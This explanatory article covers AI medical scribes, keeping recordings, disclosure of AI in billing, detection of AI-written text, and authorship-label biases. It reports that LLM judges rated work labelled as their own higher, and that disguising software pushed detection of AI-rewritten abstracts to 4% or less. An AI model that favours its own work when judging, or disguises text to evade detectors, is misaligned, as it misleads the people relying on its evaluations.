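| What source? | No | Prompt and input data | Footage used |
| What did a person do? | No | Who reviewed the output | Who signed, and how the report differs from the first draft |

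Medical drafts can be just as informative. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI drafts from 30,000 US visits in more than 50 specialties, dividing them into the smallest changes that each had a single purpose. Descriptions of what the clinician intended separated changes in meaning from changes in wording better than the raw text did. A hospital that keeps drafts would therefore still have to interpret how they differ from the signed notes. Comparing the two also wouldn't reveal that the breathlessness was missing if both omitted it.

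### Keeping the recording

Only the recording or a good transcript can reveal an omission that the doctor also missed, but GAO noted in July 2026 that some scribe products may keep neither.

An experiment with a police report shows why the original source matters even when a witness reviews the draft. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors distorted their memory, but actively looking for errors or watching body-camera footage largely prevented this. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might remember it better. But a doctor who reviews a draft hours after a visit could face a similar problem.

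A judging model that has the source may still not use it well, as Fox and colleagues showed in their tests of omissions. On ten notes where their fact-by-fact check and the best single judge disagreed, a physician on the research team agreed with the fact-by-fact check every time.

But a recording contains much more private information than a note. A patient may mention a relative's drinking or an affair that the doctor would never write down. GAO warns of data breaches and says patients may not always know that a scribe is recording. A recording could also become evidence in a lawsuit, where it might clear a doctor accused of ignoring a symptom or support the accusation.

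Deleting recordings after a month would limit the exposure, but a specialist who first questions the dose five weeks later would have nothing to check. A clinic could instead keep a random sample. If it has 2,000 visits a month and keeps 5% of the recordings, it will have 100. If 12 of the matching notes contain an error, it can estimate that 12% of all its notes do, give or take about six percentage points. That is enough to notice a very unreliable scribe, but any particular patient's recording has only a 1 in 20 chance of being kept.

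### Disclosing AI in billing codes

PHTI lists disclosure among possible responses to rising medical bills. Providers would have to say when AI generated or supported their billing codes, so that insurers and regulators could look for inflated coding. This would fill a gap in the evidence. When the insurers analysed anaemia codes, for example, they had to infer which hospitals used AI, partly from press releases.

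A yes-or-no answer about AI use would not show whether a code was correct. It would also not distinguish an AI scribe that only drafted the note from coding software that proposed the diagnosis.

Linking each code to the sentence that supports it would be more informative. The invented patient's level 4 visit depends on the sentence about her breathlessness, which the doctor added by hand. An auditor could go straight to that sentence and, if the recording still existed, listen to the relevant part. But if insurers aimed their automatic cuts at claims that disclosed AI use, practices would have a reason not to disclose it.

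### Detecting AI text afterwards

Without labels or drafts, a reader can try to identify AI text from the writing. This now works very well for text that comes entirely from a model, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested leading models and commercial detectors on essays, news, fiction and other documents. Text that a model has only edited is harder to identify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) also found this, using two detectors on research abstracts that a model had rewritten.

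| Text | Detector | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely AI-written | Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 | 97% each |
| Entirely human-written, in English | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 |
| Human text that AI rewrote or polished | Six leading models | 77–81% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 that AI rewrote | Pangram 3.2 | 64% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 that AI rewrote | GPTZero | 38% |
| AI-rewritten abstracts after software disguised them | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 4% or less |

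Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI text. In one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. The researchers counted these lightly edited texts as AI prose, but Pangram's definition requires heavier editing. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%, but nobody can say how many of those flags were mistakes, because the people who wrote the abstracts may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation instead of relying on a score.

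A model usually writes the first draft of a signed medical note and a person then edits it, which is the reverse of how an abstract is polished. The closest evidence comes from police reports. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, describes a study in which 92 senior officers read reports from a set of 80, of which 20 began as drafts from the AI tool Draft One. The officers were no better than chance at identifying those 20. Software might do better, but detectors are less reliable on text of mixed authorship. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two detectors rarely labelled human essays "AI", but wrongly flagged more of them when the researchers also counted the "mixed" label as AI use.

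Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to help the reader of a chart. It could show that a model worded the sentence about the dose, but not that the scribe wrote 50 mg and the doctor changed it, or what the patient said.

### How labels change judgments

A label is useful only if it leads the reader to a better judgment. In most experiments so far, labels have changed judgments without making them more accurate.

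Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare translated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions in the same styles, and to choose which better matched each style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

| Labels | People who chose the AI passage | Models that chose the AI passage |
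|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels on the same passages moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The bias also appeared when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. But questions of literary style have no objectively right answer, and a judge checking something factual, such as a dose, might respond differently.

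Labels can also lead models to favour work marked as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models scored sets of story ideas that they or other models had picked from a fixed list. On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and sets labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. The averages were almost the same whether the labels were true or false.

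Leaving a text unlabelled affects judgments too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as AI, and both over answers from an unknown source. People may instead trust unlabelled text more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people found unlabelled items more credible when other items carried warnings. If only recent notes in a chart have labels, a specialist might therefore trust last year's line about walking more than it deserves, while a judging model might trust it less.

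The effects of disclosing authorship depend on the task. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted research summaries more when they knew who or what had written them, even if it was a model. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested judgments of faulty arguments, a task with a better standard of accuracy than judging literature. The label barely changed the models' judgments, but people were more likely to accept a faulty argument labelled as written by a person, or by a person with AI help. A label saying that a clinician had reviewed an AI note might likewise make readers less careful, even if the clinician had only skimmed it.

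If a label lowers the scores of honest and dishonest documents alike, applicants and authors benefit from hiding their use of AI. One way to avoid this would be to give the judging model the source and date of each statement, but not who or what worded it. The model could then take into account that the line about walking was a year old, or that two notes came from one recording, without being biased by who or what wrote them. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, or whether any label helps a reader catch a wrong dose.
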